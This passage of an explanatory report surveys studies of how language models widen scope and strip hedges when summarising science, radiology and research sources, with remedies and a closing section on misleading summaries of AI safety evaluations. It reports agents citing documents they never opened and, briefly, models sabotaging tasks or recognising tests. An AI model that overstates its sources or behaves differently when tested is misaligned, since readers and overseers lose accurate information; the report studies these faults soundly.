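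The study by Peters and Chin-Yee contains a striking example. Their four older models summarised 100 abstracts from general science journals and 100 from medical journals. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals shows how many summaries in each group contained a generalised conclusion:

| Text | General science (of 100) | Medicine (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 88 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries | 88 | 34 |
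| GPT-4 Turbo summaries | 91 | 50 |
| LLaMA 2 70B summaries | 83 | 51 |
| Claude 2 summaries | 86 | 19 |

GPT-4 Turbo seems to preserve the scope of conclusions in general science and widen it in medicine. But only 12 of the general science abstracts had a restricted conclusion that it could widen. The counts therefore show that the choice of journals strongly affects the size of the result, but not that scope is harder to preserve in medicine.

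The same problem could affect certainty, so Belem and colleagues compared how models treated the least and most certain scientific findings. To rank the findings by certainty, they had GPT-5.4-mini compare each one with 25 others, in both orders, and then with several that ranked close to it. A statistical model combined the comparisons into a score for each finding. One finding near the bottom was "These models suggest opossum expansion may be facilitated by agricultural land development", and one near the top was that the activity of 456 genes "was significantly changed".

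The comparison used the 100 findings at each end of the ranking. A model that replaced every sentence with one of random certainty might strengthen 90 of the bottom 100 and weaken about 90 of the top 100, because nearly any change from either end would be toward the middle. Floor and ceiling effects alone should therefore make the share strengthened at the bottom roughly equal to the share weakened at the top. Random errors in the ranking should do the same, since they affect both ends.

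The models generally strengthened the least certain sentences more often than they weakened the most certain ones. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened at least half of the least certain group and weakened at most half of the most certain group. In radiology, the models strengthened 25% to 30% of the least certain sentences and weakened fewer than 16% of the most certain.

This reasoning assumes that the top group has as much room to fall as the bottom group has to rise, which is hard to verify. The asymmetry may also arise partly because a model can strengthen a hedged sentence just by leaving out a word, but usually has to add or replace something to weaken a firm one. Even so, the overstated output would still be unfaithful to the source.

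Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. In both fields, it weakened the most certain sentences at least as often as it strengthened the least certain ones. It seems to move sentences towards a middle level of certainty, so its errors in the two directions offset each other, although they are not rare.

### Model size

Belem and colleagues compared smaller and larger models from three developers on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. This table gives the ratios of strengthening to weakening.

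| Model | News: CD | News: ratio | Radiology: CD | Radiology: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 1.1 | 25.8% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 0.6 | 11.1% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 0.5 | 19.0% | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 2.0 | 29.1% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 1.5 | 27.0% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 1.3 | 27.4% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 1.8 | 24.3% | 1.6 |
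| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 2.5 | 18.6% | 5.0 |

With 397 findings, each percentage for news has a margin of error of up to about five points. The difference between GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 could easily be chance, but Claude's 19-point fall could not.

Model size affected the news rewrites differently in each family. Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened far fewer findings than Claude Haiku 4.5 and weakened about as many. Gemini 3.5 Flash strengthened about as many as the smaller Gemini model and weakened fewer, so it made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were strengthened findings. GPT-5.4 strengthened fewer findings than GPT-5.4 nano and weakened more, so the total number of errors was almost the same. Switching to a larger model could therefore reduce the number of errors or only change their direction.

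In radiology, the larger Claude models were no better overall, and the middle GPT model, which was also the judge, did best.

The comparison doesn't isolate size, because the Claude and Gemini models also come from different releases. Larger models don't do better on every kind of distortion, either. In the tests by Zahraei and colleagues, they tended to be less faithful to documents whose claims conflicted with the models' own stance.

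### Model generation

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded in 2025 that newer models overgeneralised more than older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception. The published odds ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The older models' ratios draw on all 200 abstracts, including the general science ones with little room for widening, while the newer models summarised only the medical ones. Using only the medical abstracts and the plain request to summarise makes the comparison fairer:

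| Family | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, of 100 (20 in the abstracts) |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34, GPT-4 Turbo 50, ChatGPT-4o 65, ChatGPT-4.5 41 |
| LLaMA | LLaMA 2 70B 51, LLaMA 3.3 70B 89 |
| Claude | Claude 2 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 |

The two LLaMA models give the clearest comparison between older and newer models. They have the same number of parameters, and the team ran both through an API at temperature 0.7, but the newer one produced generalised conclusions far more often. The GPT and Claude comparisons are less clear because the team ran the older models through the API and the later ones through chat websites.

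The Claude results also look less reassuring here than in the paper. The count doubled from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference too large to put down to chance, so Claude's summaries were also becoming broader, though from a lower starting point. Peters and Chin-Yee call Claude's lack of overgeneralisation consistent across newer and older models because none differed significantly from the abstracts.

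These findings do not conflict with the mixed results from 2026, because the earlier study compared generations of models and measured scope, while Belem and colleagues compared model sizes and measured certainty. A newer generation could widen the scope of more claims even if larger models within that generation distort certainty less than smaller ones.

We don't know whether the trend continued after March 2025. Llama 3.3, the oldest of the five main models in the 2026 study, had the highest average CD (49.4%), and the much newer GPT-5.4 nano had the lowest (30.0%). This weakly suggests progress, but the two models also differ in developer and size. A better test would apply the 2025 coding rules to summaries by current models. For now, neither a larger size nor a later release date reliably indicates that a model will preserve an author's claims.

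### Temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee report that generalised conclusions were 76% less likely at temperature 0 than at 0.7. The figure refers to odds, and comes from a regression coefficient of −1.432:

> e^(−1.432) ≈ 0.24

If half the summaries at temperature 0.7 contained a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 1. A 76% fall would bring the odds to 0.24 at temperature 0, which corresponds to a share of about 19%. The share would therefore fall by 62%, which is still a large drop. The estimate is also fairly imprecise, since the standard error implies that the odds fell by between 50% and 88%. Only 400 of the 4,300 summaries of abstracts were generated at temperature 0.

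Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, when they switched from sampling to greedy decoding (temperature 0). The increase was largest for Llama 3.3, and most of the additional changes strengthened certainty. Their main experiments used a temperature of 1 and top-p sampling at 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Mohamed and colleagues, by contrast, found that facts survived repeated translation better at low temperatures.

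Both main results could be right, because a low temperature helps only if the model's most likely wording is already faithful. The next table adds a summary to the earlier battery example, again with invented probabilities. In the summary, the model usually keeps the source's "was associated" but sometimes writes "is associated". In the paraphrase, the model is more likely to write "slowed" than "may have slowed".

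| Temperature | Summary: chance of widening the claim | Paraphrase: chance of losing the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 64% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes the error in the first case and makes it certain in the second.

The tasks make this explanation plausible. A model that summarises an abstract can reuse the authors' words, so its most likely wording may often be faithful. The test of greedy decoding covered only the two science tasks, and both prompts pushed models away from the source's wording. In the news task, the most likely wording may be a stock phrase such as "researchers have discovered".

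Alternatively, temperature may affect scope and certainty differently. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same models on both kinds of task at several temperatures and measuring scope and certainty in every output. Without such a test, we can't assume that a low temperature protects hedges.

### Repeated rewriting

Belem and colleagues also had each model rewrite its own output repeatedly, and compared each of the five successive versions with the original. For paraphrases of scientific findings, most of the distortion appeared in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. In radiology, the share of strengthened sentences grew by a further 13 to 20 percentage points after the first round, depending on the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share of weakened sentences stayed flat, and was below 15% for every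 model except Llama 3.3.

The growth is slower than simple compounding would produce. If every round had strengthened a fifth of the sentences that were still unstrengthened, the total after five rounds would have been:

> 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Claude reached 40%, so the later rounds added about five points each on average. Some sentences evidently don't change in this way, perhaps because they contain no hedges.

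Records for individual radiology sentences show why the changes build up in one direction. Once a sentence sounded more certain than its source, later rounds rarely reversed this, but sentences that had become less certain often became more certain later. This makes sense because each round starts from the previous version, so once the last hedge is gone, the model has no sign that the radiologist was in doubt.

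The shift may level off sooner in scientific text because its sentences contain fewer hedges. A finding with a single "may" can lose it in the first round, whereas a radiology sentence with "could possibly" can become firmer over several rounds. Belem and colleagues treat the difference in hedge density as consistent with this explanation, but not as proof of it.

Hedges can disappear even faster when models pass information along in an office. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a sales deal in which agents turned a manager's message into a summary, a database record and eventually an email to the customer. They ran it 150 times with ten models. Of the 146 first summaries that a judge model could assess, 137 (94%) had dropped the manager's hedge. In 50 runs, the database record and a later summary disagreed about the deal. The agent merging them chose the more committal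 version 41 times and the less committal one nine times, and never pointed out the contradiction.

The 94% figure may not apply to other messages, because the experiment varied the models and working conditions but used only one kind of deal. Extra steps were not always harmful. In 60 of the 96 runs where Ma and colleagues found some drift from the true state of the deal, a later step stopped the error before it reached the customer.

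Repeated rewriting can also add hedges if the instruction is to revise rather than paraphrase. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares reports written by flat and hierarchical teams of agents. The hierarchical teams' first drafts contained about as many hedges as the flat teams' reports. When the writing agent had to revise its draft, the final version contained clearly more hedges. Across 31 pairs of drafts, the average increase was 0.83 times the standard deviation of the changes.

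This result comes from a word list, which cannot distinguish justified doubt from evasion. The link between the number of revisions and hedging was also no longer statistically significant after adjustment for length. Still, the result fits Kirgis and colleagues' finding that research agents added caveats after critical reviews. Models may gradually lose hedges when they only have to restate a text, but add hedges the evidence doesn't justify when they have to answer criticism.

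### Scope, certainty and the conflicting model rankings

Llama 3.3 was the worst model in the 2025 study but showed no consistent shift in either direction on science sentences in 2026. Claude models were at first the most faithful, but one of them, Haiku, was later among the worst at rewriting news. One explanation for these differences is that scope and certainty are separate properties, so a model can preserve one and distort the other.

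A summary can lose a hedge without changing the scope of the claim. In the office simulation, 94% of the first summaries lost the hedge, but the judge found a change of scope in at most 3.3% of documents at any step. Scope can also change while the hedge remains, as in the 2025 summaries, where the widened claims often kept words such as "suggests" and "may".

Changing "was" to "is" also affects readers somewhat differently from deleting "may". In the survey by Peters and colleagues, conclusions in the past tense seemed narrower than generics but 0.05 points more credible on a five-point scale. Hedged conclusions seemed narrower and 0.14 points less credible. But hedges reduced perceived breadth almost as much as the past tense did, so readers don't fully separate scope from certainty.

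The judge model may also fail to separate a claim's scope from its certainty. One example in its instructions compares a flat statement that a drug is effective with a statement about what "we've seen in our trials". The explanation gives limited trial evidence as one reason the second sounds less confident. A rewrite that removes a reference to the trials could therefore count as both broader and more certain.

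Llama 3.3 was the least faithful model in both studies, which differ only on the direction of its shift. It changed the certainty of 64.0% of the scientific findings it paraphrased, more than any other main model, and had the highest average across all four sentence tasks. The studies measured separate properties, which can explain much of the difference in direction, and the task probably explains some of the rest.

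The explanation works less well for Claude. No Claude model appeared in both studies, and Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models that Belem and colleagues tested. The largest, Opus 4.7, changed fewer news rewrites than Haiku did, but more than any GPT model. The difference in task doesn't fully explain Haiku's results either. On whole abstracts, which are closer to the material in the 2025 study, Haiku strengthened 21% of the matched claims, the second-highest share among the five main models.

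Claude models may preserve scope better than certainty, or later Claude models may be less faithful than earlier ones. The rise in generalised conclusions from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat supports the second possibility. Measuring scope and certainty in the same summaries could distinguish the two, but neither study did this.

| Condition | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
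| News style instead of paraphrase | More changes in all five models, mostly strengthening | Strong for size, moderate for direction because the two measures disagree |
| Simplification instead of paraphrase | Fewer changes in four of five models | Weak, because the prompts differed |
| Radiology instead of science | Fewer changes in all five models | Moderate, because the science prompt discouraged copying |
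| Hedged source | More strengthening than floor and ceiling effects predict | Fairly strong, with GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 as partial exceptions |
| Source that is already broad | Hides further widening | Strong |
| Larger model | Better for Claude on news, mixed elsewhere | Moderate, because size and release date vary together |
| Newer generation | More widening up to March 2025, unknown since | Moderate, with the LLaMA pair as the best evidence |
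| Temperature 0 | Less widening of scope, more distortion of certainty | Weak, because no study measured both |
| Repeated paraphrase | Levels off in science, keeps strengthening in radiology | Moderate, from one study of five models |
| Repeated revision | More hedges | Weak, from word counts in 31 pairs of drafts |

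## What causes the shift, and what reduces it?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why models change an author's certainty. A model may replace the author's certainty with its own estimate of whether the claim is true, imitate the usual style of such texts, or give the decisive kind of answer that post-training rewarded. A research agent may also never have read the passages that limit a claim. More than one explanation could be true, but they predict different things.

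| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Belief | A model strengthens claims it accepts and weakens or reverses claims it rejects |
| Learned conventions | The shift depends on the style requested and the kind of source |
| Post-training | The shift grows during training on preferences, and hedges disappear whatever style the user requests |
| Unread evidence | Overstatement falls when the model receives the full documents, and a model that is given one sentence to paraphrase has no reason to overstate it |

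Remedies offer a further test, since a remedy should help most when it acts on the real cause.

### The model's own belief

Models' beliefs do not seem to drive the everyday shifts in certainty. Belem and colleagues scored how firmly models supported or opposed each scientific finding. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between this score and the direction and size of the change in certainty was about −0.1. Ignoring ties, this means that if you pick two findings at random, the one the model agreed with more was also the one it strengthened more about 45% of the time. If belief drove the shifts, this figure should be well above 50%.

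Zahraei and colleagues, however, found that belief had a large effect when documents firmly asserted something false. Both results can be right, because most published findings, such as one about walnuts and gene expression in tumours, contradict nothing that a model has learned. Suppose that a model firmly rejected 8 of the 397 findings and weakened all eight. Only about 4% of all possible pairs of findings would include one of those eight and one of the others, so even a perfect effect would raise the correlation by roughly 0.05, which a test on ordinary findings could easily miss.

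Belief therefore probably explains some rare and serious errors, such as a summary that reverses a claim, but not the much more common change from "suggests" to "shows".

### Conventions learned from text

The effect of news style is the best evidence that models apply learned conventions. Of the five main models, GPT-5.4 nano changed certainty least often in news rewrites, and it mostly kept the source's "We find" or "Our results show" instead of the stock phrases of science journalism.

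Academic writing conventions can also explain some of the weakening. In one source sentence, a yield increase "is therefore shown to be more effective" in reducing land use under certain conditions. A model's rewrite began "The results suggest". Another model rewrite, of a recommendation for longer exercise sessions, began "It is suggested that". Both openings are common in academic prose. The judge model scored both rewrites as less certain than their sources, but a trained scorer disagreed.

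Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may overgeneralise because they learned from scientific articles, whose authors often generalise beyond their own data. They point out that the models they retested overgeneralised at similar rates each time, as a learned habit would predict. But a habit learned in post-training would be just as stable, so the similar rates don't show that the habit came from the articles.

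Imitation of science journalism can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed certainty more often than the journalists whose sentences Belem and colleagues scored. The models may have learned an exaggerated version of the style, in which nearly every sentence sounds like the opening line of an article.

### Post-training that rewards decisive answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the classic evidence on post-training. It studied how models from 2022 and 2023 answered questions, and compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further with human feedback. The first two used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained on feedback used more boosters than hedges. Two smaller models in the paper's main test, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, were exceptions to this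 pattern and used more hedges than boosters.

The team then examined an open reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers during training. They gave it questions about capital cities, with answers phrased in 30 different ways.

| Phrasing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement ("It's …") | 4.03 |
| With a booster ("I'm certain it's …") | 0.82 |
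| With a hedge ("I think it's …") | −1.86 |

Most reward models convert the difference between two scores into a probability that people would prefer one answer. If this one does too, the gap between a plain and a hedged answer implies:

> 1 / (1 + e^(−5.89)) ≈ 99.7%

The people whose choices trained the reward model showed a much weaker preference against hedges than the model did. In the data sets that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. The reward model may have magnified this slight preference into a strong one. The comparison is rough, though, because the data sets covered many kinds of text, and a hedge looks especially out of place in a one-line answer about a capital city.

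Plain statements also scored higher than those strengthened with words like "clearly", so this kind of training should teach a model to delete "may" rather than add "clearly". That fits machine-learning abstracts, where hedges became rarer but assertive words did not become more common. It fits less well with the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which strengthened about a fifth of the findings that already sounded most certain.

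Some developers deliberately penalise hedges in training. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images. Without a penalty, a model could score well by hedging everything, since a judge can hardly mark "it is hard to tell" as wrong. The method therefore allows one hedge per 90 words without penalty and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each further one, so five extra hedges cut the reward by 39%.

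The rule makes sense for captions, but it would penalise summaries that faithfully keep a source's hedges. The radiology reports that Belem and colleagues used contain about 4.4 markers of uncertainty per 90 words. If the rule counted the same markers, a summary with that density would lose almost 30% of its reward per 90 words.

None of this proves that post-training causes the shift in rewriting. Zhou and colleagues studied answers to questions, where a hedge expresses the model's own doubt and people may reasonably prefer an answer without one. Belem and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they could not compare before and after. Zahraei and colleagues provide the closest evidence from summaries. The gap they measured grew during preference training, but their documents were firmly worded, so they could not show whether models lost hedges.

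Peters and Chin-Yee looked for indirect evidence that developers' later tuning for helpfulness encourages broad claims. If it does, a model still in development should make fewer of them. ChatGPT-4.5, then a "research preview", did overgeneralise less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, and a preview has normally been through post-training too.

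Researchers could test whether the shift comes from post-training or from conventions learned from the original training text by having a base model and its post-trained version paraphrase the same findings, with a few example paraphrases to show the base model the task. If both strengthened claims equally, the habit would come from the original training text.

### Documents that agents cite but do not open

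A research agent can leave out a qualification because it never saw it. Singha Roy and colleagues checked how often agents opened the pages they cited. On 65 questions from ResearcherBench, a benchmark about frontier AI research, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of its 496 cited documents (19%). In 45 of the 65 reports, it opened none. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Snippets that short would seldom include a paper's limitations.

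Claude Sonnet 5 fetched only 34 of 1,458 cited documents (2%) in full. Anthropic's search tool also returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much Sonnet read without fetching a page. The 2% is therefore not directly comparable to the 19%.

If unread pages were the main cause, the systems that opened the most documents should have smoothed the fewest claims.

| System | Cited documents opened | Claims with material smoothing |
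|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 74% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 52% |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% | 61% |

QUEST is an exception to this pattern, possibly because it receives only extracts from the pages it opens. A smaller model reads each page and selects the extracts relevant to QUEST's search. If the search is for evidence that a method works, the extracts may omit the paragraph about where the method fails.

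Unread documents cannot explain the results for paraphrases and summaries, because the whole source was in the prompt. At most, they add to an existing tendency.

### Asking for accuracy, and asking for certainty

Asking for an accurate summary produced more generalised conclusions from most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. One of their prompts included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies". Another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved results in earlier research. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, compared with only 20 of the abstracts themselves.

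| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek changed the most, and Claude was the only model that improved. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall.

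Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to how people tend to think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they stress that this is untested. Another possible explanation is that the request led models to write longer summaries, which would have given broad claims more sentences to appear in. One such claim was enough for a summary to count, and the analysis did not adjust for length. The request also didn't specify which faults to avoid, and a model could treat "The treatment is effective" as perfectly accurate.

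Belem and colleagues tried more specific instructions on the two science tasks. They added three short sentences to the prompt, one after another, and averaged the results across the five models.

| Instructions in the prompt | Paraphrases strengthened |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 26.7% |
| Preserve the meaning | 25.8% |
| Preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate | 24.6% |
| Preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, preserve the degree of certainty | 19.4% |

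The sentence about certainty had a larger effect than the other two combined. The team never tested it alone, so we can't tell whether it would work as well without them.

With all three sentences, the share of paraphrases whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and strengthening and weakening became about equally common. Most of the drop came from fewer strengthened paraphrases, as the share that were weakened fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. The paraphrases would no longer overstate certainty overall, but about two in five would still misstate how certain their source was. Some of these are probably false alarms by the judge, and correcting for the error rates in its earlier test would lower the 40% to about a third.

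In news rewriting, the changed share fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. It had started nearly 14 points higher than in paraphrasing and ended less than 2 points higher. The extra distortion in news was therefore mostly a default style that models could drop when told to, which supports the explanation that the shift comes from learned conventions.

The changes that remained need another explanation. For paraphrases, the ban on copying phrases may be part of the cause. Allowing models to copy hedges word for word would be an easy way to test this.

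### Full documents and calibration instructions together

Singha Roy and colleagues ran the most informative test of a remedy. Luna and Sonnet 5 answered 61 of the ResearcherBench questions under four conditions. Each system either searched the web as before or received the full text of the documents it had cited in its original report, with search switched off. In each case it had either the ordinary prompt or the same prompt with calibration instructions. These told it to:

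- state the conditions under which a result was shown, and not to generalise beyond them
- point out disagreements between sources
- avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources support
- avoid conclusive language unless the evidence clearly justifies it
- say so when the sources don't support a conclusion.

| Condition | Luna: material smoothing | Sonnet 5: material smoothing |
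|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

If the two remedies worked independently, adding their separate effects would predict figures of about 20% for Luna and 34% for Sonnet. The actual figures with both remedies were clearly lower. This makes sense because an agent can't report a limitation it hasn't read, and may still leave out one it has read unless the prompt asks for it.

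Providing full documents alone reduced overstatement surprisingly little. Sonnet still overstated half of its conclusions when it had every source, and the gap between the two models only shrank from about 32 points to 27. Not reading the full sources therefore explains a small part of the overstatement and very little of the difference between these models. A model's default writing style seems to matter more.

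For example, the combined remedy changed Luna's claim about how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In the original report, Luna wrote that protection of old knowledge "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The judge scored this 4 because freezing parts of a model had worked in some of the sources. When given both documents and instructions, Luna wrote that a system could protect old knowledge through either frozen parts or soft constraints, and the judge scored this 1.

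The improvement may be somewhat overstated. The instructions warn against almost exactly the faults the judge looks for, and SmoothScore does not penalise excessive caution, so some of the lower scores could come from conclusions that are now weaker than the evidence justifies. The reports also became 1.3 to 1.4 times as long and contained slightly fewer main conclusions, but that decrease is much too small to explain the drop in scores.

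Full documents also take more computation to process. In the separate test where agents revised their reports, the evidence that SmoothScore extracted raised the quality scores at least as much as the full documents did. Luna's extracts took 11,000 tokens, compared with 117,000 for the documents. A separate search for counter-evidence might therefore be a more efficient remedy, but the team scored those revisions for overall quality, not for smoothing.

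### Training and reranking

Prompting leaves many errors uncorrected, so developers may have to change the models or filter their output. Belem and colleagues suggest several ways to do this but have not tested them. A developer could fine-tune a model on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalise changes in certainty during reinforcement learning. Another option is reranking, which needs no training. The model writes several versions, a judge compares each with the source, and the system keeps one that preserves the source's level of certainty.

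If 40% of rewrites were wrong and the errors were independent, all four of four versions would be wrong only 2.6% of the time:

> 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026

The real gain would be smaller, because a sentence that goes wrong once will probably go wrong again. Researchers would also need people or a different judge to check the result, because a system that uses one judge to select versions will score well with that judge even where the judge is wrong.

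*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* shows that training can change how a model hedges, though the aim was to convey the model's own confidence rather than preserve a source's hedges. The researchers asked a model each question ten times and estimated its confidence in an answer from how rarely the other answers contradicted it. They added a matching hedge, such as "very likely", to the answer and fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. On their measure of how well hedges match confidence, 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 at first, 0.58 when the prompt asked for expressions of uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

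Training worked much better than prompting, and fine-tuning took only about two and a half hours on one processor. But the method teaches a model to express its own confidence rather than an author's. Adapting it for summaries would require training examples whose hedges match those in the source.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes another component that developers might adapt. It gives a model an answer and a list of hedges that suit a target level of confidence, then asks it to rewrite the answer at that level. Each hedge has a range of confidence instead of a single number, which suits the way people read such words. For a summary, the target could come from the source sentence. But a model does the rewriting, so this correction could introduce new shifts.

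For claims that a model rejects, Zahraei and colleagues did test a training remedy, and it roughly halved the gap in faithfulness.

### Instructions and a check that readers can use

These results suggest asking for specific features of the source instead of for accuracy in general. For a single text, a user could write:

> Summarise the text below. Keep each claim as certain as the author made it, and copy the author's hedge if no other word is equally strong. Report results in the past tense and say who or what was studied. Keep any stated limit that affects the main result. If you disagree with a claim, report it as written and put your comment in a separate note.

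For a report from several sources, the user should supply the full documents where possible and add:

The section should give the conditions under which the sources showed each conclusion and say where the sources disagree. It should draw a combined conclusion only if a source tested the combination.

Nobody has tested this exact wording. The parts about certainty, conditions and disagreement are based on instructions that reduced errors in the experiments. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the past tense, and suggest that developers could add that instruction to users' prompts automatically.

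Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the agent had to choose one and dropped qualifications to justify its choice. Asking what the evidence shows about each approach allows a mixed answer.

No instruction removes the need to check an important summary. Suppose the engineers' report reads:

> We tested 40 coated and 40 uncoated battery cells over 300 charge cycles at 25 °C. The coated cells lost 6% of their capacity and the uncoated cells 9%. The coating may have slowed the growth of a resistive layer, but we did not examine the electrodes. We did not test below freezing.

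A model summarises it like this:

> A new coating reduces capacity loss in lithium-ion batteries by a third. It works by slowing the growth of a resistive layer on the electrode, and it may help batteries last longer in cold climates.

You can check the summary by splitting it into claims, finding the source sentence for each, and identifying the smallest change that would make the claim faithful.

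| Claim in the summary | What the source supports | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| The coating reduces capacity loss in lithium-ion batteries by a third | The figure is right, but only for the cells tested at 25 °C | Use the past tense and name the cells and the temperature |
| It works by slowing the growth of a resistive layer | The engineers suggest this as a possibility and did not examine the electrodes | Restore "may have" and the caveat |
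| It may help in cold climates | Nothing, since nobody tested the cells below freezing | Delete the claim |

Then read the source again from the beginning and look for limits that the summary leaves out. This second pass finds the sentence about freezing, which no claim in a shorter summary might have led you to. The repaired version reads:

> In tests of 80 battery cells at 25 °C, those with a new coating lost a third less capacity than the rest. The coating may have slowed the growth of a resistive layer, but the engineers did not examine the electrodes or test below freezing.

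It is only about ten words longer than the faulty summary. It still omits the 300 charge cycles, which is fine for a general reader but not for an engineer who needs a battery to last 3,000 cycles.

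## Are AI safety evaluation results distorted in the same way?

AI companies and outside testers publish results on whether a model could help with a cyberattack, deceive its users or speed up AI research. The documents are long and technical, so most people learn about them from summaries, some written by language models. The main studies of rewriting used scientific papers, radiology reports and research questions, not safety evaluations. An answer therefore has to be inferred from those studies' findings, a few real summaries and the way safety results depend on their caveats.

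### What a safety result means

Developers publish test results in a system card, which accompanies a new model, or in a risk report, which combines many tests into an argument about how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it could do without them, so the result does not describe the version the public uses. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan relays the company's warning that even the order of the answer options can change scores. Anthropic also explained that by "safer" than a predecessor, it means that a model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A summary that keeps "safer" but omits the tests makes the claim broader, much as a rewrite can turn a finding about 40 battery cells into one about all batteries.

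Results also depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails with a poor prompt and a small budget may succeed with better tools and more attempts. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard to elicit it. Even a success shows only the minimum the model can do.

Companies compare results with thresholds they set in advance. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Rewriting this statement as Astra "reached" the Critical level makes it stronger, even though OpenAI later rated the model Critical.

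Summaries can also confuse "no evidence of" with "evidence of no". Suppose that a model sabotages one coding task in 1,000. The chance that 100 tests reveal nothing is:

> 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If a model sabotaged one task in 1,000, testers who ran 100 tests would probably see no sabotage and could truthfully write that they found no evidence of it. If they ran 3,000 tests without an incident, they would have good grounds to say that the rate is below one in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass them all only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

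Some results have names that are easy to misread. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. A ten-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. In a January 2026 post on the measure's limitations, one of the researchers behind it had to explain that this doesn't mean the model can work alone for ten hours (METR, 2026). The researcher also thought that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

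### A review that agreed for an unexpected reason

In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

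All three of these summaries are constructed:

| Constructed summary | Kind | Caveat lost |
|---|---|---|
| METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. | Falsely reassuring | The risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough |
| METR found that Anthropic's report is far from adequate for ruling out misaligned models. | Falsely alarming | METR's best guess was still that the risk was low |
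| METR's best guess is that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. | Faithful | None of the main ones |

Both summaries are misleading, although every statement in them is true. The first could pass a test for expressed certainty with little or no penalty, since "agreed" is only slightly firmer than "best guess". But a reader would take that summary as an endorsement of Anthropic's precautions and expect the risk to stay low. If the risk was low because the model's capabilities were limited, it could rise with the next model.

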